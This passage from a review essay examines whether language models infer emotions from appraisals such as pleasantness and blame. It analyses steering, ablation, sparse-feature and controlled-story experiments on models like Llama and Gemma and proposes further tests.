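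The most interesting results came from changing two appraisals together. Raising pleasantness alone increased both joy and pride, and adding a change in other-agency separated them. Lowering other-agency favoured pride when the researchers made the event more pleasant, and guilt and fear when they made it less pleasant. This is the pattern the combination test requires. But as the earlier example with four emotions showed, adding the effects of the two appraisals is enough to produce the right labels, so shares of answers can't show whether the model did anything more complex.

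Appraisal theory doesn't fully account for the guilt result, because lowering other-agency doesn't make the person in the story responsible. When the car's brake cable snaps, neither the owner nor her brother is to blame, and the theory predicts sadness more than guilt. In their introduction, Tak and colleagues describe raising self-agency to turn sadness into guilt. In their example, two students find an exam hard, and the one who could have done better by studying more feels guilty, while the one who couldn't have feels sad. But the charts show no change to self-agency. If the procedure held self-agency fixed while lowering other-agency, guilt rose without any change in how responsible the person was predicted to feel. The model may have moved towards an emotion that goes with low other-agency in the data.

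The last of the three appraisals that the charts show the researchers changing was predictability. In the middle layers, making a pleasant event less predictable moved answers from pride to surprise. Making an unpleasant event less predictable favoured fear over anger. Both changes fit the theory, and the second concerns the difference between anger and fear, which valence and arousal describe poorly.

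These experiments test only some of the main appraisal dimensions. Predictability and pleasantness at most approximate certainty and goal-congruence, respectively. The dataset has a scale for whether an event supported the person's goals, but the charts show no intervention on it. The experiments therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes something pleasant from something the person wanted.

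### Earlier and later layers

Tak and colleagues repeated the interventions at each of Llama's 16 layers. Adding the vectors in the early layers changed the answers, but often in ways that made no psychological sense. For example, strongly raising pleasantness there led to less joy and pride. Changes that made sense appeared only in the middle layers, most clearly at layer 9.

The researchers suggest in the main text that later layers overwrite an early change, which could explain why an intervention does nothing, but not why raising pleasantness would make joy less common. Their suggestion in the appendix fits better. There they propose that the early layers have not yet formed a linear representation of appraisals, so the vectors there don't correspond to much. The early layers also had the largest cosines between appraisal and emotion vectors, so in this model, an arrangement of vectors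 that matched theory was a poor guide to whether steering would work.

In the later layers, the changes had much less effect. The main text describes them as totally ineffective, while the appendix reports smaller shifts. The near-zero cosines could explain this, since a push along an appraisal vector barely changes an emotion's score when the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

Another experiment supports this explanation. When Tak and colleagues added an emotion's own vector instead of an appraisal vector, the model's answer changed to that emotion much more reliably after layer 9, especially with a strong push. Steering therefore still works in the later layers. These pushes covered three layers at a time, so their effects are not directly comparable with those of the appraisal vectors.

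### What the charts leave out

The charts show how many stories received each label, but most don't show which stories changed labels. If raising pleasantness makes the model label more stories "pride", it could previously have labelled those stories "joy" or "guilt", which would be quite different effects. One diagram traces the stories from their old labels to their new ones, but only for pleasantness at layer 9. The paper gives almost no exact figures for the appraisal interventions, so readers can't tell how many percentage points a label gained.

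Restricting the model to 13 answers also affects the results. The list omits gratitude, the obvious response to something good that somebody else has done. When the researchers raised both pleasantness and other-agency, the model could move towards joy or trust but could not name gratitude. The restriction could also hide damage, because the method would return the highest-scoring label even if strong steering had left the model unable to write a sensible sentence. Tak and colleagues recommend testing steered models on standard language tasks to check for unintended disruption.

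The experiment used only stories that Llama had given the same label as the writer, so whenever Llama's answer changed, it no longer matched the writer's label. The experiment therefore can't show whether correcting a mistaken appraisal would correct a mistaken emotion. The selection also left few examples of some emotions.

The researchers do not appear to have compared the appraisal vectors with random vectors of equal length. They used random vectors only in the knockout test. Raising and lowering an appraisal by the same amount had different effects, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the results. But a random direction and its opposite would probably also favour different emotions. Testing a set of random directions would show how often such shifts agree with the theory by chance. It seems unlikely that all the results in the table would do so, but estimating that probability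 requires the comparison.

Later studies of emotion vectors include controls of this kind. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes emotion information from a model's hidden states and compares the result with removing 50 random sets of directions per model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also includes random directions in its experiments.

### Later attempts in other models

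The *Semantic Primes* paper of July 2026 contains the closest repetition. Its main aim was to compare appraisals with Wierzbicka's basic words, which it did by steering with appraisal vectors trained on the same dataset. The main test again used Llama 3.2 1B, at layer 11 instead of layer 9.

The author first repeated the search for the important layers. Swapping hidden states changed the answer most often at layer 10, where it succeeded in about 80% of cases, in good agreement with the original study. Emotion probes were most accurate later, at layer 13 (0.943).

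For each of four emotions, the author then added the appraisal vector most closely associated with it. These were own responsibility (self-agency, which Tak and colleagues' charts leave out) for guilt, other people's responsibility for anger, pleasantness for joy and unpleasantness for sadness. The length of each added vector was a fixed fraction of the hidden state's usual length, so the strengths are easier to interpret than in the original experiment. But the paper's description of the steering test doesn't mention removing what the appraisal vectors share, so the responsibility vectors may also have changed the appraisal of pleasantness.

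In the earlier comparison with semantic primes, appraisal vectors raised the target emotion's score much less than the emotion's own vector did, but much more than a random vector, whose average effect was close to zero. The random vector partly supplies the control that the original study lacked. Random vectors may still have changed the answers, because increases for some emotions and decreases for others could cancel out in the average.

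Appraisal vectors were also less precise than the emotions' own vectors. The selectivity score, which measures how far a push favours the intended emotion over the others, was 0.31 for single appraisals and 0.78 for emotion vectors. The score for single appraisals fell slightly, to 0.27, where the test depended on who was responsible. That is disappointing for appraisal theory, since agency is supposed to be the best way to tell unpleasant emotions apart.

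The evidence from larger models is thin. In Gemma 2 9B, the author tested a combination of appraisal vectors and a vector taken from a written description of the appraisals. The reported increases are 0.41 and 0.74, and the larger one seems to belong to the written description. The emotion's own vector produced an increase of 1.82, and a random vector about 0.10. The description vector may carry the general content of the text as well as the appraisals, so even the increase of 0.74 is weak evidence that appraisals steer this model. In OLMo 2 7B, adding an emotion's own vector lowered that emotion's score, so the author considered the test uninformative and left out its results.

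Other researchers have steered emotions in larger models without using appraisals. Choi and Weber used the 80-layer Llama 3 70B and added directions that lead from one emotion to another. Such a direction already separates, say, anger from sadness, so moving along it provides little evidence about whether blame plays a part. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* reports over 99% accuracy in making Llama 3.2 3B express six basic emotions by adjusting the units that drive each emotion. That work concerns the emotion in the model's own writing, whereas Tak and colleagues asked the model to infer what somebody else felt.

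The vectors in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* come closer to an appraisal, since valence resembles pleasantness. But the researchers built them from passages about states such as contentment, relief, distress and dread, not from people's ratings of events. Steering with these vectors can't separate the effect of judging an event pleasant from the effect of a pleasant emotion.

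## Whether the interventions show that appraisal drives the inference

When Tak and colleagues added appraisal vectors to a small Llama model, the emotion it named changed, mostly in the way appraisal theory predicts. Early in their paper, they say that the model uses internal appraisal structures to recognise the emotion, but in the limitations section they say that appraisals may be "merely correlated with emotions", or that the causal order may be reversed.

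The experiment does establish one causal claim. The researchers changed only the hidden state, so the added vector must have changed the answer. But they don't know what in the vector was responsible, and at least three explanations fit:

- The model works out the appraisals and infers the emotion from them.
- The model works out appraisals and emotions separately from the story, and the appraisal vector also contains some information about emotion.
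- The model settles on an emotion first and works out the appraisals from it, much as a reader who has decided that a character is angry may look for somebody she blames.

If the third explanation is right, changing the appraisal alone should not affect the emotion. Steering with an appraisal vector would change the emotion only if the vector also contained information about emotion. The second and third explanations therefore both depend on an overlap between appraisal vectors and emotion vectors.

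### What an appraisal vector may contain

Before steering with an appraisal vector, Tak and colleagues removed what it shared with the other appraisal vectors, but not what it shared with the emotion vectors. The resulting vector could therefore still have a large cosine with the anger vector, in which case adding it would raise the anger score directly.

The steering results are therefore not independent of the cosine similarities. If the other-agency vector points partly towards anger, we should expect steering with it to produce more anger. The steering result also shows that later layers respond to that direction, but steering with emotion vectors had already shown that they respond to emotion directions. The paper reports cosines only for the original appraisal vectors, so it is unclear how much the cleaned ones overlap with the emotion vectors.

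An appraisal vector could even consist entirely of emotion information. Suppose that everyone who reports a given emotion also gives the same other-agency rating, and let $m_e$ be that rating for emotion $e$. Let $u_e$ be the vector that a least-squares regression finds for predicting whether a story has the label $e$. The same kind of regression on the other-agency ratings then gives

$$v_{\text{other}} = \sum_e m_e\,u_e.$$

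If the data contained only anger, with a rating of 4.5, and guilt, with a rating of 1.5, the other-agency vector would be $4.5\,u_{\text{anger}} + 1.5\,u_{\text{guilt}}$. Every story that isn't about anger would then be about guilt, so $u_{\text{guilt}} = -u_{\text{anger}}$ and the sum is $3\,u_{\text{anger}}$. This multiple of the anger vector would still predict the ratings perfectly, and adding it would turn guilt into anger.

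Real ratings vary among people who report the same emotion, so real appraisal vectors probably contain information beyond the emotion label. Researchers could check by testing the other-agency vector on stories about anger alone. If it gives lower scores to people angry with themselves than to people angry with somebody else, it contains information about agency that the label doesn't supply. Tak and colleagues report only how well each vector predicts ratings across all emotions together.

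Overlap between appraisal and emotion vectors would also explain why steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering along an appraisal vector should change the answer only where the two kinds of vector overlap and the model responds to the emotion vectors. The early layers met only the first condition, and the late layers met only the second. A model that inferred emotions from appraisals in its middle layers could produce the same pattern, so the success at layer 9 doesn't favour either explanation.

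### Two systems with the same answers

An inference and a stored correlation can give identical results. Suppose that a hidden state contains only two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for other-agency, and that each emotion's score is a weighted sum of the two, with its own weights. A story about something bad that the person mostly caused puts the state at $(-0.5, -0.1)$. Suppose researchers then add 0.4 to other-agency.

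| Emotion | Weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 0.3) | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| Pride | (1, −0.5) | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Anger | (−1, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Guilt | (−1, −0.8) | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The answer changes from guilt to anger, as appraisal theory predicts.

A system could produce these numbers by inference if it worked out from the story how pleasant the event was and who caused it, recorded the two ratings, and calculated the emotions from them.

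Another system has only a correlational layout, so it computes emotion scores directly from a story's position, without using an appraisal. The researchers found the two axes by looking for directions that predict people's ratings. Stories about anger lie further along the other-agency axis than stories about guilt because the two kinds of story differ in that way in the training text. This system has the same weights as the first, so the push has the same effect in both.

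The example also reproduces one of the more impressive results at layer 9, where combining high pleasantness with low other-agency led to pride instead of joy. At $(0.5, 0.1)$, joy scores 0.53 and pride 0.45. Lowering other-agency by 0.4 changes the scores to 0.41 for joy and 0.65 for pride.

### Whether appraisals come first

In Llama 3.2 1B, the appraisal and emotion probes levelled off at about the same layer, and the appraisal probes did badly in the early layers, where the cosines were highest. If the model infers emotions from appraisals, one might instead expect probes to detect the appraisals in earlier layers than the emotions.

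The early layers may still contain appraisals in a form that linear probes can't read. Tak and colleagues' nonlinear probe found emotion information there that a linear probe missed. But they used it only for emotions, so the result doesn't show whether appraisals are there too, let alone whether they come first. A more powerful probe may also get some of its accuracy by combining clues that the model hasn't yet combined.

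This reply also weakens the evidence from the high early cosines, because linear vectors would represent such appraisals poorly.

The timing evidence doesn't rule out inference from appraisals either. The appraisal probes read only the last token of the prompt. The model could compute who was to blame while processing the story, and attention could then carry that information to the last token along with other information about the emotion. Probes there would detect the appraisal and the emotion at about the same layer, even if the appraisal came first. The model could also compute the appraisal and infer the emotion from it within a single layer, using attention for the first step and the feed-forward unit for the second.

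Probing appraisals at every word of a story, with both kinds of probe, would show more clearly whether appraisals appear before the emotion. Even if they do, the model might not use them to infer the emotion.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Five further experiments would provide better evidence than cosine similarities or the existing steering results.

| Experiment | Result favouring inference from appraisals | Result counting against it |
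|---|---|---|
| Remove emotion directions from an appraisal vector before steering | The emotion still changes | The emotion no longer changes |
| Change the story but hold the appraisal fixed | Much of the change in emotion disappears | The emotion changes as usual |
| Steer the emotion and read the appraisals in later layers | The appraisals hardly change | The appraisals change to fit the emotion |
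| Steer with random directions of equal size | Few of them match the theory's predictions | Many of them do |
| Train the appraisal vector without certain emotions | It still separates those emotions | It no longer separates them |

The first experiment addresses the overlap directly. Researchers would extend the cleaning to the emotion vectors:

$$z'_a = (I - P_{V,W})\,v_a,$$

where $P_{V,W}$ projects onto the space spanned by the other appraisal vectors and all the emotion vectors. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and the dataset has only 13 emotions, so there is plenty of room for something to remain.

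Suppose the invented example has a third number that also represents other-agency but has a weight of zero for every emotion. In the system that only stores correlations, adding 0.4 to this number leaves guilt at 0.58 and anger at 0.42. Suppose also that the inferring system adds this number to its other-agency rating at a later stage, before calculating the emotions. The same addition then changes its scores to 0.26 for guilt and 0.74 for anger, so the two systems now give different answers.

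A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because if the model builds its representation of anger partly from appraisals, removing the anger direction could also remove appraisal information the model uses. A positive result would still need checking, because linear emotion vectors may miss some of the emotion information in a hidden state.

The second experiment is a version of the mediation test. Suppose that in one story a woman forgets her handbrake, and in another her brother forgets it. Researchers would run the second story while setting other-agency to its value in the first:

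$$h \leftarrow h + (v \cdot h_{\text{first}} - v \cdot h)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

If the model infers anger from the brother's responsibility, holding that appraisal fixed should remove much of the anger. But this result would be convincing only if the vector $v$ had no emotion component, because otherwise the intervention would also hold part of the emotion fixed. In the example with two numbers, resetting other-agency from 0.3 to −0.1 brings back guilt in both systems.

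The third experiment tests for the reverse order. Researchers would remove the appraisal directions from the guilt vector, add what remains, and see whether the model's later layers represent the person as more responsible. Tak and colleagues added emotion vectors but recorded only the emotion the model named. Researchers can also ask a similar question in words, by giving a model the emotion and asking for the appraisals. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), the appraisals that models gave differed between emotions, except that Llama 3's ratings of people's own and others' accountability showed no reliable differences. But a model's answers to direct questions about appraisals may not reflect what it does when it only has to name an emotion.

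Comparing the appraisal vectors with random directions would rule out chance, but not the possibility that the appraisal vectors work because they overlap with the emotion vectors. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and an emotion vector is typically about 0.02 in size. Most random directions would therefore push the model only slightly towards any emotion, and an appraisal vector with some emotion content could easily have a larger effect. Random mixtures of the emotion vectors would be a stricter comparison, because they would affect emotions strongly without being designed to follow appraisal theory.

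Strong steering may also damage the model in ways that a restricted list of answers would hide. Choi and Weber steered a model along a direction from joy to anger, and three raters who didn't know the condition agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy, but became incoherent and full of garbled profanity when steered towards anger.

The last experiment tests whether an appraisal vector is merely a mixture of the emotions in its training data. Researchers could train the other-agency vector without any stories about anger or guilt, then see whether it can turn guilt into anger. A mixture might still do this if anger lies close to a training emotion such as disgust, so it would be best to leave out related emotions too.

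No one appears to have published results from the first, second, third or fifth experiment for appraisal vectors. The random vectors in *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* partly cover the fourth experiment, but the paper reports only their average effect on a target emotion's score. The literature review in *Too Categorical to be Human*, which includes work from 2026, cites only Tak and colleagues for changing a model's inferred emotion by intervening on its appraisals.

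### Neurons for emotion attributes

An earlier experiment had a better random control, but it also had a form of the overlap problem. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. In each of 27 tasks, the model judged whether Reddit comments expressed a particular emotion. Its accuracy ranged from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude.

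People rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, similarity to six facial expressions, and six appraisals, including fairness, control and expectedness. The researchers then looked for neurons, individual units in the model's feed-forward layers, that matched each attribute. A neuron matched fairness if its activity differed most between emotions that people had rated differently on fairness. For each attribute, the researchers set between 1,500 and 6,000 of the best-matching neurons, out of 36,864 in total, to zero and repeated the tasks. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from setting the same number of random neurons to zero.

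For 12 of the 14 attributes, removing the matching neurons did reliably more damage at some or all of the neuron counts tested. The exceptions were similarity to a disgusted face and an appraisal of how much an event related to oneself. Attributes that mattered more in people's judgements of how similar emotions are also tended to matter more in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47 when the researchers removed 4,000 neurons.

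This is good evidence that the chosen neurons help the model recognise emotions, but much weaker evidence that the model uses appraisals to do so. Li and colleagues chose them by how the neurons responded to prompts for the 27 emotions, without giving the model any comments to interpret. A "fairness neuron" is therefore one that responds differently to emotions that differ in fairness. Removing neurons that distinguish emotions should make emotion recognition worse even if the model never judges an event to be unfair.

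A more specific prediction is that removing the fairness neurons would harm anger recognition more than grief recognition. Li and colleagues tested whether the 27 tasks fell into distinct groups by how much they depended on an attribute, and found no evidence that they did. But a test for distinct groups could miss gradual differences between emotions.

### Circuits for expressing emotions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a study of how models express emotions, also compares chosen units with random ones. Wang and colleagues used 480 short descriptions, made by giving each of 160 everyday situations a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They told Llama 3.2 3B to reply with a particular emotion, such as anger, and recorded its hidden states. For each description, they subtracted the average hidden state across six emotions, which removed much of the content the replies shared.

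The researchers then identified the neurons and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that pushed the hidden state most strongly towards each emotion. Removing the top two to four neurons in every layer greatly weakened the emotion in the hidden states, and removing up to 128 weakened it only slightly more. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Stimulating the chosen units strengthened the emotion when the prompt no longer asked for it.

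The researchers combined the most important units across layers into a "circuit" for each emotion. Different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). Stimulating a circuit produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies to new descriptions, according to a rating procedure based on GPT-4o-mini. Adding emotion vectors instead did so in 91.22%.

The circuits worked almost equally well whether the described outcome was good or bad. Stimulating the anger circuit produced an angry reply in 98.75% of cases after a good outcome and 97.50% after a bad one. The model could therefore express anger about good news, without the appraisals that normally go with anger. An appraisal vector that overlapped with such a circuit could also change a model's answer without any inference about who was to blame.

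Wang and colleagues conclude that emotional expression comes from internal computation and isn't a surface effect of word co-occurrence. Their results show that specific internal units matter. But a model could have learned those units from co-occurrence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses a theory of emotion.

The researchers repeated the work on Qwen2.5 7B, where adding emotion vectors succeeded in over 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but in under 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suspect safety training made the model resist negative emotions. If so, steering with an appraisal vector could fail in some models for reasons unrelated to how they infer emotions.

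### Sparse emotion features

More recent work has studied emotion inference itself, with smaller and more specific interventions. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, examined seven Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features chosen from thousands:

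$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength, and most strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature represents a single idea.

The researchers gave the models 9,870 descriptions of events whose writers had reported one of six emotions. They looked for features that were strongly active for a particular emotion, set each one to zero, and measured how the emotion's score changed. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions, an average of 251 per model. These are the averages across models and types of autoencoder:

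| Emotion | Number of features | Average effect of each on the emotion's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |

Fear depended on a few strong features and disgust on many weak ones. In Gemma 2 9B, removing an emotion's features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers in the earliest layers where they appeared, but up to about 80% in the final layers.

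Disgust and anger also overlapped more than any other pair of emotions. On average, 12% of the features in either set belonged to both, and the strengths of the two sets correlated at 0.48 across descriptions. When the researchers copied disgust features from one description into another, the answer often changed to anger instead of disgust. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this overlap may come from the labels, since someone who reports disgust at an event may also have been angry about it.

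Appraisal theory suggests another possible reason for the overlap between disgust and anger. In some models, the disgust examples fell into two groups, one about contamination and the body and the other about people breaking social norms. Disgust at a colleague who steals from a charity involves blame, as anger usually does, whereas disgust at mould in a sandwich may not. If the overlap came mainly from norm-based disgust, it would suggest that appraisals help to organise the features. But the researchers identified the groups by inspecting examples, and larger models divided disgust further, so the groups may only reflect different kinds of event.

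The features can also improve a model's answers. Shu and colleagues trained one multiplier for each selected feature and left the rest of the model unchanged. The average F1 score, which combines how many cases of an emotion a model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion, rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Disgust gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.68. To check whether the improvement depended on obvious word cues, they removed descriptions containing words or word pairs closely tied to one emotion and balanced the labels. The average score still rose, from 0.54 to 0.65. The features therefore do more than detect those cues, but they could still rely on subtler correlations. Shu and colleagues say that the features reflect statistical patterns and don't imply human-like emotional reasoning.

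Their last experiment on how the features work comes closest to a mediation test. They removed an emotion's features at one layer, then restored its features at the next layer where any had been found. If $s$ is the emotion's score, the share of the lost score that returns is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{removed, then restored}} - s_{\text{removed}}}{s_{\text{normal}} - s_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Restoring the later features recovered 73% to 105% of the loss for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust. Much of the earlier features' effect therefore passes through the later ones. But both sets represent the same emotion, and each layer adds to a running total, so the later features may largely carry forward what was already there. To test whether appraisals contribute to emotions, researchers could remove features for another person's responsibility at an earlier layer and restore anger features at a later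 one. They would first need to check that the responsibility features did not themselves point towards anger.

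## What happens when the described situation or appraisal is changed

Researchers can also change the text a model reads instead of editing its hidden states directly. If a model treats "she blames him" as a reason for "she is angry", adding or removing the blame should change the emotion it names. This method works on any model that answers questions, even if its weights are secret, and it avoids the problem of appraisal vectors that also contain emotion. But it shows only which answers the model gives to which texts, and texts that mention blame also tend to mention anger. The most useful experiments therefore change as few words as possible.

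### Early comparisons

The earliest studies compared whole stories. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) tested three OpenAI models on a clinical questionnaire about stress, which contains 18 stories that develop in stages. In nine, something unpleasant happens that the person may still be able to influence, such as criticism from colleagues. In the other nine, the person suffers a loss, such as a close friend moving away. In an earlier study, 100 adults had judged that people have less control in the loss stories.

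GPT-4's ratings of control fell as the stories got worse, as people's did, but it rated control about the same in both kinds of story. The older text-davinci-003 rated control differently in the two kinds, but it always gave the lowest possible rating to the chance that the situation would change by itself. When the researchers told the models to answer as a depressed person would, ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed their answers in the direction theory predicts. All three models could be quite sensitive to the wording of the questions. The two kinds of story also differ in much more than control, so it is hard to say what a model was responding to.

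Zhan and colleagues compared models' appraisal ratings of Covid-19 forum posts with those of human annotators. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.388 on average, while the two annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.497. None of the five open models scored above 0.225. The researchers didn't alter the posts, so the comparison shows how well a model can identify appraisals in a text, but not whether it uses them to infer emotions.

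In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) had GPT-4 rate Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.945 for pleasantness and 0.887 for whether the character had caused the situation. A classifier using ten of GPT-4's appraisal ratings was 94.5% accurate at identifying which of 20 emotions a story was meant to evoke. With people's ratings on the same scales, the accuracy was 45.8%.

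That gap probably overstates GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 rated each story eight times, with minimal randomness and only the character's name changed. A classifier trained on some of those ratings could recognise the same story in the others, unless the researchers kept all of a story's ratings in either the training set or the test set, and they don't report doing this.

Tak and Gratch also used 1,200 event descriptions from crowd-enVENT, each rated by its writer and five readers. GPT-4 agreed more closely with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of 21 appraisals. For example, its agreement on other people's responsibility was 0.75 with readers and 0.585 with writers, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 therefore judges these events much as an outside observer would. Observers are the right comparison for testing the everyday theory of emotion, because that theory describes how people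 judge others.

### Changing only what someone wants

Later work used stories that differ in a single respect. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) started with 20 background stories. For each, a language model wrote two possible outcomes and two appraisals, each in two versions. The stories express these appraisals as what the person wants, believes or expects. The researchers combined these parts into 1,280 items, half of which also show a facial expression. They collected about 20 answers per item from a total of 567 people.

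In one story, a student called Amy applies to two colleges. She wants to go to one and not the other, and she gets into only one of them. She also believes either that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random. These are the emotions that appraisal theory predicts:

| Amy wants | Amy gets into | She thinks she has influence | She thinks it is mostly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| State college | State college | Joyful | Grateful |
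| State college | Private college | Frustrated | Disappointed |
| Private college | State college | Frustrated | Disappointed |
| Private college | Private college | Joyful | Grateful |

Suppose Amy gets into the state college. In one version of the story, she wants the state college and not the private one, and in the other, she wants the private college and not the state one. Both versions contain exactly the same words, so averaging their word embeddings, as Hollowell did, would give identical results. A system that ignores word order could therefore be right about Amy's emotion in only one version. To get both right, a model has to relate what Amy wants to what she got.

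The table is also a stricter combination test than the earlier example with pride and guilt, in which simple addition always gave the right label. Let $J(w, o)$ be the score for a happy emotion when Amy wants college $w$ and gets into college $o$, with $s$ for the state college and $p$ for the private one. If her wish and the outcome each added a fixed amount to the score, then

$$J(s,s) + J(p,p) = J(s,p) + J(p,s).$$

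But the two cases on the left are happy and the two on the right are unhappy, so the left side should be larger. A system that only adds separate effects can get at most three of the four cases correct.

The same limit applies to reasoning backwards, when a model must use Amy's feelings and the college that accepted her to infer which college she wanted. Gandhi and colleagues measured how often three models chose the same answer as most people, first answering directly and then writing out their reasoning.

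| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.1% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 79.7% |

Claude's second figure, 88.1%, is outside its printed confidence interval of 75% to 80%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. For comparison, individual people agreed with the majority 86.1% of the time.

If the majority nearly always followed the theory, a system that only added separate effects could reach about 75%. All three models scored below this when they answered directly and above it when they wrote out their reasoning. This supports the conclusion, which Gandhi and colleagues don't draw, that with written reasoning the models could relate a wish to an outcome in a way that addition can't reproduce. The direct answers could come from adding separate effects or from making the right inference unreliably,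 since either could produce a score of about 70%.

When the models had to name the emotion, Claude agreed with the majority on 62.3% of the items about goals and control. Individual people did so on 64.0%, and guessing would give 25%. These scores are for single items, so we can't infer much from them about matched pairs. A model that gets 62.3% of items right could get both versions right in anywhere from 25% to 62% of pairs.

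The models did worse at inferring whether a person felt safe. Claude's answer matched the majority's in 60.9% of cases, compared with 70.3% for individual people. Claude did better than individuals at inferring whether someone felt in control (86.8% against 72.8%).

### Fairness, blame and broken promises

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* tests more of the appraisals that are supposed to distinguish unpleasant emotions from one another. In its stories, two people promise to cooperate, then each decides whether to keep the promise. One story is the "Split or Steal" game that Houlihan and colleagues used in their model of how people infer emotions. The others are about a business deal and a couple deciding whether to commit to each other.

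Each text gives both choices, which makes four possible outcomes. It may also say that the main character thinks the outcome is fair or unfair, and that he holds himself, the other person or both responsible. Either statement can be left out, so there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. Three stories in three wordings each bring the total to 432 items.

The researchers gave the items to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and o3-mini. When the models chose one of six emotions, they gave the answer that theory predicts in 52.0% (Llama) to 57.9% (Gemma) of cases, compared with about 17% for guessing. The models also rated how strongly the character would feel each emotion, on a three-point scale.

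Those ratings are relevant to the combination test, which is a test of whether the effect of one appraisal depends on another. In most cases, the effect of fairness depended on the outcome, and this interaction was statistically reliable. Anger tended to be highest when the character had kept his promise and the other person had broken it. But when the text said that the character found the outcome unfair, some models, including Gemma, rated his anger as high regardless of what had happened.

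A short rating scale can produce an interaction even when the layout is purely additive. Suppose a model starts at 1, "not angry", adds 2 points for a betrayal and 2 for the word "unfair", and can't go above 3. It will answer 3 for either one alone and for both together, so "unfair" adds 2 points when there is no betrayal and none when there is. Gemma's ratings fit this description fairly well, so the interaction is weak evidence that the models combine appraisals as the theory predicts.

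Responsibility hardly affected the ratings. Even after a betrayal, anger was no higher when the text said the character blamed the other person. None of the three-way interactions between outcome, fairness and responsibility was statistically reliable. The researchers conclude that the models don't combine the outcome with both appraisals when they rate how strong an emotion is.

Another possible reason for the missing effect on anger is that saying John blames Bill adds little when John splits and Bill steals, because the reader already knows who is to blame. No people answered these items, so it is unclear how much difference the statement should make. It ought to matter more when both players steal, because John could then blame either of them. As the results stand, the models did not pass the combination test and showed little sign of using stated responsibility.

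Another 150 items test reasoning in the opposite direction, from the character's emotion alone to what the two people chose. The models generally linked anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character cooperates and the other person doesn't. They rarely chose the outcome in which both break their promise, although it leaves the character just as badly off.

Because the question allows only one answer, a good reasoner would choose a one-sided betrayal every time if it were the most likely cause of all three emotions. The answers therefore don't necessarily show confusion between similar emotions, which is how the researchers interpret them. Ong and colleagues avoided this problem in their gambling experiments by asking people how likely each prize was. Asking how likely each cause is could do the same here.

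The models were more consistent about goals. For example, o3-mini rated joyful characters two points higher than angry ones on whether the outcome met their goals, the largest possible difference on a three-point scale.

### Swapping the explanation of a real event

For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot interview 1,000 people in the UK and the US about a recent, emotionally significant event in their lives. The chatbot asked what had happened, what they had wanted and how it had left them feeling, then turned their answers into a short account.

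The narrators then explained their appraisals in their own words, answering questions about how much the event mattered (relevance), whether things went as expected (certainty), how it helped or hurt them (congruence), whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible (accountability). They also rated 22 more specific statements on a five-point scale, chose emotion labels, and rated how positive and how negative they had felt. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each imagined being the narrator and answered the same questions.

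Narrators and observers sometimes appraised an event differently. One narrator described the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother and said it hadn't really helped or hurt them. An observer answered, "It hurt me as someone who I knew died."

Sun and colleagues used such disagreements to test six models. A model first read an account together with the narrator's explanation, and rated the narrator's appraisals and emotions. It then read the same account with an observer's explanation in place of the narrator's. For each of the 22 statements, the researchers used only cases in which the narrator and the observer had given ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint. They calculated

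$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = f(s, r_{\text{obs}}) - f(s, r_{\text{narr}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{people}} = a_{\text{obs}} - a_{\text{narr}},$$

where $s$ is the account, $r$ an explanation, $f$ the model's rating and $a$ a person's rating. They then correlated the two differences across accounts. A high correlation means that the model's ratings moved in line with the difference between the two people. It says nothing about the size of the movement, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers repeated the analysis with the strength of positive and negative feelings, and with how often each emotion label occurred.

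The correlations for appraisal ratings were moderate to strong on most dimensions for three models and weaker for the other three. The table compares these correlations with each model's performance when given only the accounts. The emotion columns give F1 scores for matching the narrator's labels, and lower values in the error column are better. The figures for human observers come from the 500 accounts they read.

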